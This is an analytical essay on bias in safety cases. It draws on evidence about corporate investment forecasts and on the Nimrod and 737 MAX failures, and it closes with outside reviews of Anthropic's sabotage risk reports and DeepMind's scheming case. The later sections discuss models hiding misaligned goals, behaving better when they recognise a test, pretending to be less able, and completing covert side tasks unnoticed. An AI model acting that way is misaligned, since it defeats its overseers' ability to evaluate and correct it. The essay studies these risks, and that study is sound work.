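Firms with more severe conflicts rely more on firm-wide pay and less on raised hurdle rates. The difference in pay is fairly reliable, as it remains when Hoang and colleagues control for the firm's size, debt and other characteristics. The difference in hurdle rates is less reliable, as it is no longer statistically significant in the same analysis. Size seems to matter more for hurdle rates, since 65% of large firms rated a raised hurdle rate as important, against 36% of small ones. A single rule is probably cheaper for a big company than judging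 managers' honesty case by case.

Headquarters also keeps more control where conflicts are severe. It lets divisions spend 32% of the capital budget without approval, compared with 44% in the other firms. It is more likely to limit a division to the cash it generates (41% against 18%). Finance chiefs there also put more weight on what top management knows independently of the divisions.

We can't tell from this whether the remedies work, because the finance chiefs only rated how important they were, and nobody compared forecasts before and after a remedy. Finance chiefs reported upward bias about as often in firms with severe conflicts of interest (52.4%) as in firms with milder ones (50.0%). The remedies may have offset the extra temptation in firms with severe conflicts, or most of the optimism may not come from conflicts of interest. The sample is also too small to rule out a real difference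 between the two groups, which could be 20 percentage points in either direction.

Finance chiefs' opinions of the forecasts may also depend on how long they have been in the job. Of those with four years or less, 60% said that forecasts were too high, compared with 42% of those who had served longer. The difference is only marginally significant, so it could be chance. If it is real, newcomers may see the exaggeration more clearly, or experienced finance chiefs may have taught their managers not to exaggerate.

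### Measured errors

Studies that compared forecasts with results are better evidence than opinions, but there are few good ones. Linder (2005), in *Fifty years of Research on Accuracy of Capital Expenditure Project Estimates*, reviewed 25 studies from between 1954 and 2002. The ones with usable measurements mostly cover a handful of companies:

| Projects | Year published | Result compared with forecast |
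|---|---|---|
| Investments at one US manufacturer | 1959 | Savings 5.6% lower overall |
| About 280 projects at three large US industrial firms | 1960 | Profitability 99%, 77% and 96% of forecast |
| 50 projects at one large US firm | 1970 | 110% of forecast for cost-cutting, 60% for expansion, 10% for new products |
| Investments at four large US companies | 1975 | Cash flow about 10% lower |
| 44 process plants using new technology | 1981 | Estimates from early in the engineering work covered 78% of the final cost |

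Joseph Bower, who did the 1970 study, thought the gap between cost-cutting and new products arose simply because cost savings are easier to predict than the prices and volumes of future sales. Similarly, cost estimates for the process plants were worst where the technology differed most from that of earlier plants, and more than half of the plants missed their production goals in the second six months after start-up. A safety case for a new AI model probably has more in common with the forecasts for these plants than with a proposal to replace an old machine.

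Not every company overestimates. A study of 246 British companies, published in 1958, found large errors but little bias. In almost three-quarters of the companies, actual earnings differed from the forecast by more than half, and the correlation between the two was only 0.13. The companies underestimated earnings about as often as they overestimated them, so ignorance seems a better explanation than advocacy. In a 1966 survey of 38 Finnish firms, 75% said that they typically did better than forecast. Nine years later, about 70% of the Finnish firms surveyed still underestimated the benefits of their investments, although about 85% often overspent at the outset.

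In a larger American study from 1976, Richard Van Vleck surveyed 241 big companies in 21 industries and found that optimistic planning accounted for nearly three times as many misses as pessimistic planning. The optimistic misses were typically 5% to 15%, and the pessimistic ones 5% to 10%. Optimism was at least as common as pessimism in every industry.

The direction of the bias probably depends on what the forecaster gains. Bromiley (1987), in *Do Forecasts Produced By Organizations Reflect Anchoring and Adjustment?*, looked for one psychological bias in company forecasts and found that the biases varied with the organisation and the item being forecast. Managers have a reason to forecast high revenue when they want money for a project, but once headquarters turns the forecast into a target, they have a reason to forecast less so that the target is easier to hit. Accountants call this understatement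 budgetary slack, as the American Accounting Association's *Does Involving Managers in Budgets Lead to More Pessimistic Forecasts?* explains.

In an earlier study of American heavy manufacturers, Bromiley found that some companies kept an optimistic set of forecasts to motivate lower-level managers, an "accurate" set for top management and a conservative set for bankers. An AI company can't easily do this if its leaders and the public read the same safety case, but its leaders then have no version written only for them.

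Linder criticizes this whole literature. Many studies used small samples or didn't record whether the forecasts were too high or too low, and some compared results with forecasts only for a project's early years. Companies with embarrassing records may also have declined to take part. The measured average shortfalls for mixed groups of projects, about 1% to 23%, could therefore be too low.

### Mistakes, lies or selection?

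The best-known figures on large projects come from a 2002 study by Bent Flyvbjerg, Mette Skamris Holm and Søren Buhl, which compared the estimated and actual costs of 258 railways, bridges, tunnels and roads in 20 countries. Almost nine in ten cost more than estimated. The average overrun was 28% across all projects, 45% for rail and 20% for roads. Governments paid for many of these projects, but their promoters, like divisional managers, had to compete for limited funds.

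Flyvbjerg and his colleagues concluded that the promoters had lied. They argued that honest mistakes should include both overestimates and underestimates of cost, and should shrink as forecasters learn. But nearly all the errors were underestimates, and they had not shrunk in 70 years.

But sincere optimism also biases estimates in one direction. People who plan a project tend to imagine it going well and neglect how similar projects turned out, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky called the planning fallacy. This bias could easily last for 70 years if each project has a new team with little reason to study the last one. Flyvbjerg later treated optimism and deliberate misrepresentation as joint causes.

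Selection can produce lopsided errors too. Jonas Eliasson and Mogens Fosgerau made this argument about transport projects in 2013. How far it goes depends on how many proposals the approver rejects. Take the earlier example of the selection effect, in which every author is honest and the error varies as much as true quality does. The share of accepted proposals that turn out worse than their estimates is then:

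```
share that fall short = 1/2 + 1/2 * (share of proposals rejected)
```

If headquarters rejects 22% of proposals, as in the European survey, 61% of the approved ones would fall short even without any bias. A finance chief who saw that record could reasonably say that forecasts are too high on average. So the survey's 50.9% is weak evidence of dishonesty, or even of optimism. For selection alone to make nine in ten approved projects fall short, an approver would have to reject 80% of proposals. That may be realistic for some public works, where many schemes never get built.

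Peter Love and other construction researchers object that Flyvbjerg measured overruns from an early estimate, made before anyone had settled the design, so that later additions to a project count as overruns. The choice of estimate matters. For the process plants in Linder's review, estimates made early in the engineering work covered 78% of the final cost, while those made at the start of construction covered 93%. The objection is reasonable if the question is whether builders control their costs, but proposals should be judged by the early estimate, because the approver relied on it.

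Finance officers disagree about whether managers overstate revenue forecasts on purpose. Stephen Pruitt and Lawrence Gitman surveyed the 500 largest American industrial companies in 1986 and received 121 answers. 80% of respondents thought that the revenue forecasts in proposals were overstated, and 43% thought that the required outlays were generally understated. *Managerial Conservatism and Rational Information Acquisition* (Rasmusen, 1992) reports that 37% thought the overstated revenues were intentional and 36% attributed them to inexperience. Rasmusen also shows that a selection effect would justify some caution about forecasts even if neither explanation were true.

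In the same survey, 59% agreed that people who evaluate forecasts generally consider them optimistic and adjust for it, while 20% disagreed. This adjustment penalises managers who don't inflate their forecasts.

The evidence does not settle this dispute. I suspect that all of these causes operate and that their relative importance differs between companies.

### Authors who gain nothing from the decision

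Finance chiefs rate pay tied to company-wide results highest among remedies for biased proposals. But at the car company that Wouters and Stadtherr studied, a senior accountant steered forecasts even though his bonus depended mainly on the company's overall results and his evaluation would have been the same whichever investments it chose.

The accountant had to assess whether brands in the same group should share platforms, the underbodies on which a manufacturer builds several models. He was convinced that sharing made sense for one size of car but doubted that it was worth a fight for another. The forecast for the first size showed a gain of $990 million, including $400 million from economies of scale. (The researchers altered the figures to disguise the company.) The accountants' forecast for the second had question marks instead of figures for economies of scale and the total, although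 the items with numbers added up to a gain of $300 million.

Their reason for the difference was that both platforms for the second size of car already had large volumes, which made any effect of scale hard to estimate. A reader who saw only one of the forecasts would have had little cause to object. The group kept separate platforms for the second size and eventually adopted a shared one for the first, as the accountant had wanted.

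A different senior accountant handled the other decision, whether petrol and electric cars should share a single design. He thought the engineers were ignoring the drawbacks of sharing. But the forecast for the board gave the single design higher net earnings than separate designs: $3.1 billion against $2.1 billion if the company sold every model in both versions, and $1.4 billion against $1.3 billion if it sold some only as electric cars. The accountants had also calculated that the single design would add about $1,000 to the cost of each petrol car. The chief executive seized on that number, and the company ended up with separate designs.

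The company may well have chosen correctly, since the accountants considered the earnings figures very uncertain. But the episode shows how an author can influence a decision by making one number more prominent than another. In the invented safety case for model M, the author could put the monitor's 1-in-100 miss rate in the summary and mention the traffic that bypasses the monitor only in an appendix.

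Both accountants believed they were helping the company, so paying them according to its results gave them no reason to stop and may even have encouraged them. The second was also pushing against the option most of his colleagues wanted. Safety staff who distrust a training team could slant a case against a launch in the same way, although they would face more resistance from the rest of the company.

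### Influence at headquarters

A proposal can also succeed because of who sends it. In a model that David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein published in 2000, managers of weak divisions spend time improving their chances of a job elsewhere, because they have less to lose by neglecting their own business. To keep them, the chief executive gives them bigger investment budgets rather than higher pay, which would use up money the chief executive could spend in other ways. Weak divisions therefore get too much capital, even if headquarters isn't misled by their forecasts.

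Oguzhan Ozbas and Scharfstein looked for such distortions in 2010 by comparing divisions of conglomerates with independent companies. In industries with good prospects, as judged by stock-market values, divisions outside a conglomerate's main line of business invested less than similar independent companies did. The difference was greater where top managers owned few shares in the conglomerate, which suggests that the managers' own interests contributed to it. But conglomerates differ from independent companies in many other ways, so the comparison can't prove that internal politics caused the difference.

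The European finance chiefs' answers give this theory only modest support. About 47% said that they at least sometimes spread capital more evenly than financial criteria suggest, but only 12% did so often or always. Of the 54 who did so at least sometimes, 37% considered what a budget signals about a division's future an important reason, and 13% said the same of keeping divisional managers. The second reason is closest to Scharfstein and Stein's model. Finance chiefs may be reluctant to admit to giving colleagues capital to keep them happy, so the 13% could be too low.

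In a 2013 study of large American companies, Ran Duchin and Denis Sosyura found that divisional managers with social ties to the chief executive received more capital. These ties mattered more than seniority or a seat on the board. In companies with weak governance, connections were associated with worse investment decisions, which is consistent with favouritism. Where headquarters had trouble understanding its divisions, connections were associated with better decisions, presumably because the chief executive trusted what a friend reported.

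A safety case author who knows the chief executive well might similarly find it easier to pass on bad news, or to get a weak case accepted. Leaders at an AI company often depend on specialists to interpret the evidence, so keeping authors at a distance could do harm. It would be safer to let authors and leaders talk freely but have someone else check the case.

### How far the comparison carries over to safety cases

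A finance chief can find out that a division exaggerates by comparing its forecasts with results. Suppose the forecasts are 10% too high on average, with a standard deviation of 25% across projects. After 25 projects, the standard error of the average is five percentage points, which is small enough to reveal the bias. A headquarters that approves 16 proposals a year would reach 25 in under two years, but it would then have to wait for the results.

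Wouters and Stadtherr point out that forecasters are more likely to introduce bias when others will find it hard to detect. Claims about catastrophe could therefore be more biased than claims about revenue, because they are harder to check against results. If the true chance of catastrophe is one in 100 per year, it takes about 300 years of operation to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Running ten models at once would shorten the wait to about 30 years, which is still too long for someone approving a safety case to check a claim this way.

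A company can check many of the smaller claims in a safety case against results. Within weeks, it can find out whether its monitor reads all of a model's traffic, or how often users get past a safeguard. A team that is repeatedly too optimistic about these claims has probably been too optimistic about the risk of catastrophe as well. The inference is imperfect, because a team may be more careful with claims that others can check.

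The costs of error are also more lopsided in a safety case than in an investment proposal. A company that builds the $10 million factory from the earlier example can't lose much more than $10 million on it. Now suppose that releasing an AI model is worth $1 billion, and that a disaster would cost the world $1 trillion. The release is worthwhile if the chance of disaster is below one in 1,000. If the team estimates one in 2,000 and the true chance is one in 200, accepting the case leads to an expected loss of $4 billion. If the team estimates one in 200 and the true chance is one in 2,000, rejecting the case forgoes an expected gain of only $0.5 billion. A bias that would be tolerable in a factory proposal could therefore be unacceptable in a safety case, especially because the company would bear only part of a disaster's cost.

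The size of the bias in safety cases is hard to infer from the bias in investment proposals. Forecasts of costs and revenues are often off by 10% or 30%, whereas experts may disagree about the risk of a catastrophe by a factor of 10 or more. Small biases can also compound, as in the earlier example of a five-factor risk estimate, but nobody has measured the bias in the individual judgements in a safety case.

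Safety cases could be less biased than investment proposals for two reasons. Their writers are often safety staff, who don't own the project. Safety cases also don't usually compete for a fixed budget, so their writers have less need to make stronger claims than other teams. But divisions that compete for money have a reason to expose one another's exaggerations, and people who write safety cases may have no rivals to do this.

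The finance chiefs' favourite remedies don't all suit safety cases. Pay tied to firm-wide performance and post-audits work best when results show whether a forecast was right. In a year without a catastrophe, staff would get the same bonus whether the claimed risk was accurate or far too low. Requiring information that headquarters can check, which 69% of finance chiefs rated as important, looks more promising because an approver can check it before anything goes wrong.

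## What went wrong with safety cases in older industries?

Evidence that an approver can check is useful only if somebody checks it. In the best-documented failure of a safety case, the author, the customer who had to approve the work and a paid independent adviser all let the case through with its most dangerous hazard unresolved.

### The Nimrod

Britain's Royal Air Force had flown Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft since 1969. On 2 September 2006, one of them, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. A Harrier pilot saw it explode six minutes after the first fire warning (Haddon-Cave, 2013, *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*). All 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of a government inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave, then a barrister, concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented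 the loss.

The danger built up over 20 years. Around 1969 Hawker Siddeley fitted a duct that carried very hot air across the lower fuselage. British Aerospace connected a cooling system to it around 1979, and added permanent in-flight refuelling equipment around 1989. After that, fuel that overflowed during refuelling could run back along the aircraft and reach exposed metal at about 400 degrees, in a bay that had no fire protection and that the crew couldn't get to.

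The Nimrod safety case took from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to passages of the Review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. BAE Systems, the successor to both companies that had designed the dangerous parts, wrote the first two phases, and the Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team, which was also the customer, did the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The crews and engineers at the Nimrod's home base had no part in the case and very few knew it existed, which Haddon-Cave (2017) lists among its most troubling features in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*.

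When BAE handed over its work in 2004, it had left 40% of the hazards "open", meaning nobody had settled how to deal with them, and 30% "unclassified". Hazard H73, the fire risk from the hot duct, was both. According to the Review's executive summary, BAE gave the impression that the job was complete and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards remained. The project team did not read the reports carefully. QinetiQ sent someone poorly briefed to the key meeting, and later signed off the work without reading any of BAE's reports.

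The project team then classified the remaining hazards itself and rated H73 "tolerable". In November 2004 the duct burst on another Nimrod, XV227. The team finished the safety case four months later without considering how the burst affected it.

Several statements in the case were plainly false. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, written by the regulator that the ministry set up after the accident, goes through them:

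| Statement in the safety case | The aircraft |
|---|---|
| A fire detection and suppression system protected the zone | The zone had neither |
| The hot duct was in use only while the engines started | Hot air ran through it routinely in flight |
| Insulation kept the ducts' surfaces cooler than the air inside | Some ducting had no insulation, and elsewhere it had gaps or was in poor condition |
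| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | Couplings leaked about 30 times a year in 1988, and once a fortnight by 2006 |

At one leak per million hours, about 3,000 aircraft flying day and night would together have one leak a fortnight. A mechanic who worked on Nimrods could have corrected that figure in an afternoon, and probably the rest of the table.

Haddon-Cave's main explanation was a shared assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The safety case's authors thought they were documenting something everyone already knew, so they collected old design records instead of looking for gaps. Haddon-Cave compared this to archaeology. People who believe an aircraft is safe will also see less urgency in an open hazard and less reason to read a long report about it.

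The flying record was weaker evidence than it seemed. The full combination of duct, cooling system and refuelling equipment had existed for about 16 years, not 30. The air force had also lost at least three Nimrods to other causes, including one whose crew ditched in the sea because they couldn't put out a fire.

The Nimrod example only partly matches the pattern of an author who needs approval. The aircraft was already in service, so BAE's stake was in finishing a contract and being paid, not in getting a project started. It mainly misrepresented how much of the work it had done. The project team needed the aircraft to keep flying, and its department had orders to cut costs by 20% in five years. The assumption that the aircraft was "safe anyway" looks more like sincere motivated reasoning, and QinetiQ's failure looks more like neglect. BAE apologised and accepted full responsibility for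 failing to follow its own procedures in its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009).

The same faults had appeared on the railways. After the Ladbroke Grove train crash of 1999, which killed 31 people, a senior railway inspector told Lord Cullen's inquiry that safety cases written by outside consultants were completely ineffective. Another witness complained that auditors followed paper trails and rarely asked whether the case itself was adequate. Haddon-Cave found that military safety cases in general tended to give the answer the customer or designer wanted.

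Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but renaming them "risk cases", to make clear that they were about managing risk, not assuming safety. He also wanted the armed services and their regulator to write them, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft, because they have the most to lose from an error. The ministry accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, according to his statement *Nimrod Review* (2009). Feakins and colleagues note that it has since considered risk cases and rejected them.

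### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a single faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high. Boeing had not written a safety case. In American civil aviation, a manufacturer instead shows that its design complies with a long list of specific rules. The regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), lets some of the manufacturer's own employees check compliance on its behalf, so Boeing was paying people who acted for the FAA.

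In September 2020, the transportation committee of the US House of Representatives published the longest official inquiry. It found that Boeing was under heavy pressure to catch up with a rival Airbus model and to avoid requiring simulator training for pilots. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if regulators required that training. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly in a simulator, and called the result catastrophic. The certification work assumed pilots would respond within four seconds. Boeing did not tell the FAA about the test, and neither did the employees acting for the FAA who knew of it.

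The committee obtained an internal Boeing survey from 2016 in which 39% of the responding employees with delegated authority said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% said they worried about the consequences of reporting it. In October 2019, a panel of ten aviation authorities also reported signs of undue pressure on these employees, and said the FAA had known too little about MCAS to judge it properly.

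In a January 2021 settlement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. As a result, the FAA left the system out of its report on pilot training, and airlines' manuals didn't mention it. A jury later acquitted one of the two pilots of fraud.

A committee advising the transportation secretary had concluded in January 2020 that delegation was sound and should continue. American airliners had an excellent safety record under it, and the FAA has far too few engineers to check everything itself. But the two crashes show that information can fail to reach an approver even without a safety case. This matters for the best-known criticism of safety cases, which blames the format itself.

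### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who studies accidents, criticizes safety cases in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2016, first circulated in 2011). Her argument starts from confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. An engineer who has to show that a system is safe will look for evidence of safety. Because the designers were already trying to make the system safe, this mostly repeats their work and misses whatever they missed.

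She thinks the bias then spreads to the approver. A regulator who reads a long, orderly argument for safety tends to adopt the author's way of thinking about the system and stop acting as an adversary. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) notes that her criticisms closely match Haddon-Cave's findings.

Leveson proposes giving safety engineers the opposite job: showing that the system is unsafe. They start from an unwanted outcome and work backwards through every way the system could cause it. For the Nimrod, they would have started from "fuel touches hot metal" and asked where that could happen, which would have led them to the bay and the gaps in its insulation. They should begin while the design can still change.

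Trying to show that a system is unsafe has an advantage in logic, since one route to a fire is enough to refute a claim of safety, whereas no number of uneventful flights can prove it. But a search that finds nothing is hard to interpret. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a system has a serious flaw. If the searchers would find such a flaw 80% of the time, a clean result lowers the chance to 17%. If they would find it only 30% of the time, a clean result lowers it to 41%:

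```
chance of a flaw after a clean search = (1 - d) / (2 - d)

d = 0.8:  0.2 / 1.2 = 0.17
d = 0.3:  0.7 / 1.7 = 0.41          (d = chance of finding a flaw that exists)
```

Somebody therefore has to argue that the search was good enough, which is itself a small safety case. Leveson's proposal changes what engineers do before they write, but it doesn't remove the need for a case or the temptation to overstate it. A company that wants to launch could also assign the search to people who aren't very good at it.

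### The replies

Defenders of safety cases often blame bad practice for the failures. Tim Kelly of the University of York, who did much to develop the diagrams engineers use to set out safety arguments, described seven traps in a 2008 article, *Are Safety Cases Working?* One is the "apologetic" safety case, whose author starts after the design is final. If the evidence is poor by then, a redesign may cost too much, so the author makes the best argument the evidence allows. Another is an imbalance of skills, because many organisations train people to write safety cases but not to challenge them. Kelly thought the method depended on having someone who could read a case and argue back.

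Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020) give a more qualified defence of safety cases. They argue that some objections rest on false premises, such as the idea that engineers only write a safety case at the end of development, but they consider the risk of confirmation bias a credible objection. Hobbs (2015) goes further in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* and says that producing a safety case without this bias is extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible.

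Haddon-Cave partly agrees with the defenders, calling safety cases invaluable when people use them properly. But if defenders blame every failure on bad practice, no accident could ever count against the method. He also found the same dozen shortcomings across military safety cases, so the failures weren't isolated. A method that experienced companies often get wrong is risky to rely on, even if it works well when experts use it.

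Peter Ladkin, a computer scientist who works on system safety, made a different argument against the confirmation-bias objection. In Ladkin (2014), a post in the mailing-list thread *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, he asked why, if confirmation bias was such a problem, the manufacturers' employees who approve designs for the FAA didn't suffer from it "in spades". Civil aviation was very safe, though its approvers had at least as much reason to be biased. A contributor to a related thread, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, wrote that the assessors he knew worked the same way with or without safety cases, and that he saw no systematic bias.

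The 737 MAX has since weakened Ladkin's example. But it doesn't prove Leveson right, because Boeing's approvers made their mistakes without a safety case. Conflicts of interest and missing information may do more damage than the safety case format.

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, two computer scientists who have worked on safety cases for many years, first set out a revised method in 2020, called Assurance 2.0, that makes doubts part of the case. Anyone who sees a problem with a step attaches it to that step as a defeater, which the author has to investigate. If the doubt is right, the author must change the system or the argument; otherwise, the author records why it is wrong so that the next reader doesn't have to start again. The approver then sees any remaining doubts and decides whether they are small enough to accept.

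They also ask more of the evidence. A piece of evidence counts in favour of a claim only if it would be less likely were the claim false. The Nimrod's flying record does poorly on this test. Compare a safe design with a dangerous one that has a 2% chance each year of a fatal fire somewhere in the fleet:

```
chance of no such fire in 30 years, safe design:        about 1
chance of no such fire in 30 years, dangerous design:   0.98^30 = 0.55

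strength of the evidence = 1 / 0.55 = 1.8
```

Someone who began with even odds that the design was safe would be about 65% confident after 30 years without incident, but only 58% confident after the 16 years for which the dangerous combination had existed. An author who had to write that number down would have found it hard to keep treating the aircraft as "safe anyway".

John Goodenough and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed a related method, eliminative argumentation, which measures confidence by how many of the listed doubts the author has eliminated. But an author who wants the case accepted can favour easy doubts. A team that lists ten easy doubts and answers them all scores ten out of ten, while a more careful team that lists twenty hard ones and answers fifteen scores lower. Listing doubts explicitly is therefore most useful when someone other than the author proposes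 them.

Taken that far, the replies come close to what Leveson wants. A challenger can arrange the strongest defeaters into a counter-case, a structured argument that the system has not been shown to be safe. Some outside reviews of AI companies' safety cases now use these methods. Leveson still disagrees with Bloomfield and Rushby about where to start. She wants the search for danger to come first and shape the design, while they are content for the author to argue for safety as long as others attack the argument. Her order seems better for a system that engineers are still designing.

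The form of the diagram may also matter. Haddon-Cave warned that the usual notation puts "the system is safe" at the top, as in the invented case for model M, and encourages the author to fill in whatever supports it. Kelly and his York colleague John McDermid suggested arguing that "the risks are controlled" instead, and listing where they are not. This change is easy to adopt, but an optimistic author could fill in that diagram just as selectively.

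### Do safety cases reduce accidents?

Nobody really knows what went wrong. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins observe that it isn't known whether most safety activities, including safety cases, work and are worth their cost.

Much of the literature is opinion. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) reports interviews with nine practitioners and safety experts, who generally found the cases helpful for communicating about safety and managing problems across specialities. But nine is a small sample, and people who write safety cases for a living are likely to think well of them. A safety case could also help colleagues communicate without making the product safer.

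Methods for scoring the strength of a case are also poorly tested. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA reviewed the proposed methods in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*. They knew of little evidence that any of them would give trustworthy results when used by working engineers. The inventors seldom ran experiments or checked their methods against past cases, and usually offered one example in which the answer looked plausible. The newer remedies have the same weakness. Bloomfield and Rushby give good reasons for recording defeaters, but no measurements of whether doing so helps.

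Accident records don't settle the question. Serious leaks of oil and gas became less common after Britain began to require safety cases for offshore platforms. But the government made several other changes at about the same time, including moving offshore safety to a different regulator. Detailed leak records began only in 1992, just before the new rules took effect, so there is hardly any earlier data to compare.

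Critics of safety cases can point to the US Navy's SUBSAFE programme, which Leveson admires. The navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963. It then introduced strict rules on design, materials and physical evidence of compliance, and has not lost a submarine certified under them since. SUBSAFE shows that a dangerous industry can become very safe without British-style safety cases. But the rules may not explain all of the improvement, because submarines, their crews and their missions changed too. A navy that owns and operates its submarines also has a stronger interest in knowing whether they are safe than a contractor who is paid to finish a report.

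Major accidents are so rare that even a large benefit from safety cases would be hard to see. Suppose an industry averages two major accidents a decade, and safety cases halve that rate. There would still be a 26% chance of two or more in the next decade. If safety cases did nothing, there would be a 41% chance of one or none, a result that a hopeful regulator might easily mistake for success.

Smaller questions would be easier to answer. The contributor who saw no bias among assessors also mentioned companies that submit the same evidence for the same equipment both to a civil aviation authority and under a safety-case regime. A researcher could compare which faults the two sets of assessors find. Another could plant known errors in a safety case and count how many reviewers notice them. These could resemble the error in the Nimrod safety case, which mistakenly included a fire suppression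 system that did not exist.

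## What have outside reviewers found in AI companies' safety cases?

METR, the nonprofit that reviewed Anthropic's pilot, published reviews of five Anthropic safety cases between October 2025 and November 2026. It agreed with Anthropic's conclusion every time, although it once found the evidence in the case inadequate. Another outside team reviewed a Google DeepMind case. Almost all the faults the reviewers found made a case look stronger than it was, but reviewers mostly look for that kind of fault.

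### Anthropic's pilot report, October 2025

For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR material that the public did not see, including the unredacted report, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, sample data from earlier tests of the models' behaviour, and the evidence Anthropic had used to conclude that Opus 4 was below an important capability threshold. METR also interviewed key employees and asked whether anyone at Anthropic had blown the whistle on the report or the work behind it.

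METR graded 16 claims. It agreed with 14 and mostly agreed with the other two. It found significant problems with the reasoning behind three claims and with the information supplied for three, but none that threatened the conclusion that the risk of sabotage was very low.

The main disagreement was about how a model might hide bad intentions. Models like Opus 4 write out their reasoning before they answer, and Bowman and colleagues argued that Opus 4 could not reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks. METR replied that a model might not need to write down a bad goal to act on it, but thought this unlikely because earlier models had shown little sign of it and Opus 4's abilities were limited.

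Some of the smaller faults are easier to judge from outside. Bowman and colleagues counted Opus 4's susceptibility to trick prompts as a sign that it could not carry out complex plans. METR saw hardly any connection between the two, and METR seems right, since a gullible person can still be a good programmer. Bowman and colleagues also argued that a misaligned model would gain little by pretending to be less able, because a model that seems less able gets fewer chances to do harm. METR pointed out that such a model might wait for a better chance. Bowman and colleagues described Opus 4 as error-prone on tasks longer than tens of minutes, but METR thought that an expensive set-up, such as one that compares a thousand attempts, might make it reliable on hour-long software tasks. METR added that even this would be far below the ability needed for serious sabotage.

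Anthropic corrected many faults before METR published its review. An earlier draft of the review listed six significant faults and 17 minor ones, while the published version lists three significant and nine minor. Some of those 12 were new, so more than 11 of the original 23 no longer appeared. Published reviews can therefore understate how many faults the first drafts of safety cases contained.

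### Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026

Anthropic's next sabotage report covered Claude Opus 4.6. METR reviewed two versions, dated 11 February and 3 March. It again saw the full text and the draft internal review, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of its questions.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* was more critical than its review of the pilot, even when assessing the later version of the report. METR agreed with ten of the 15 claims, mostly agreed with four and was uncertain about one. It found significant problems with the reasoning behind seven, compared with three of 16 in the pilot.

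METR was uncertain about the claim that Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. A model that recognises it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, may behave better than it does in real use. METR thought Anthropic had not analysed this properly. Other testing had also found some mild misbehaviour that Anthropic had missed in its own assessment, so METR suspected there was more.

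METR's other big objection was that the report gave little evidence about the upper limit of what Opus 4.6 could do by itself. The main evidence was a small survey of Anthropic's employees, and METR doubted that it would reliably catch a worrying new ability. METR wanted falsifiable predictions about which long tasks the model could and could not complete.

One experiment measured whether Opus 4.6 could finish a suspicious side task during ordinary work without attracting attention. Anthropic had called the score roughly the most the model could achieve, but METR expected that further training could raise it. However, Anthropic told METR privately that the experiment had methodological problems and that the model was probably worse at the task than reported. METR became slightly less worried about the model and slightly more worried about mistakes in the report's other experiments.

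Anthropic also told METR that it had scanned its training tasks to see whether they rewarded harmful tendencies, such as seeking power, and that the scan had failed on 4% of them. A basic manual check suggested that those tasks were no worse than the rest, so METR considered this a minor issue.

METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but said it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident or a dramatic new capability emerging. Those weeks are useful evidence about what the model can do, because many people were trying it, but almost no evidence about rare disasters, which even a dangerous model would be unlikely to cause so soon. Anthropic's leaders did not yet have this evidence when they decided to launch.

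### Google DeepMind's scheming case, April 2026

The DeepMind review is the only one of the six that METR did not write. In 2025 Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not do severe harm by scheming, meaning covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) examined it in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, using the Assurance 2.0 method, which Bloomfield had developed with Rushby. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months, or about four person-months in total. DeepMind clarified the main claim before the review began and could comment on a draft at the end, but the reviewers otherwise worked from published documents.

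The case has two steps:

To do severe harm, a scheming model would need both to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans and to understand its own circumstances (situational awareness).

2. In tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these.

Therefore it cannot do severe harm by scheming.
```

If step 1 is wrong, the test results in step 2 don't matter much. DeepMind supported the part about stealth by claiming that humans under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, so a model under similar oversight would have to be exceptionally stealthy to do so. Barrett and colleagues found only a short paragraph of argument for this and offered two counter-examples. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed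 faulty software that sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm more than $460 million. In both cases, people with access to an important system caused the harm without stealth when the usual checks failed.

The CrowdStrike example is stronger than the Knight Capital one. DeepMind didn't define severe harm, so Barrett and colleagues had to choose their own definition, with a financial threshold of $1 billion, and Knight Capital lost less than half of that. DeepMind could also reply that both were accidents at other companies, whereas its claim was about deliberate sabotage under its own oversight. But if a careless engineer can do billions of dollars of damage with one bad update, a saboteur with the same access could presumably do it too. The CrowdStrike example therefore weakens DeepMind's general claim, though it can't show that Google's own checks would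 fail.

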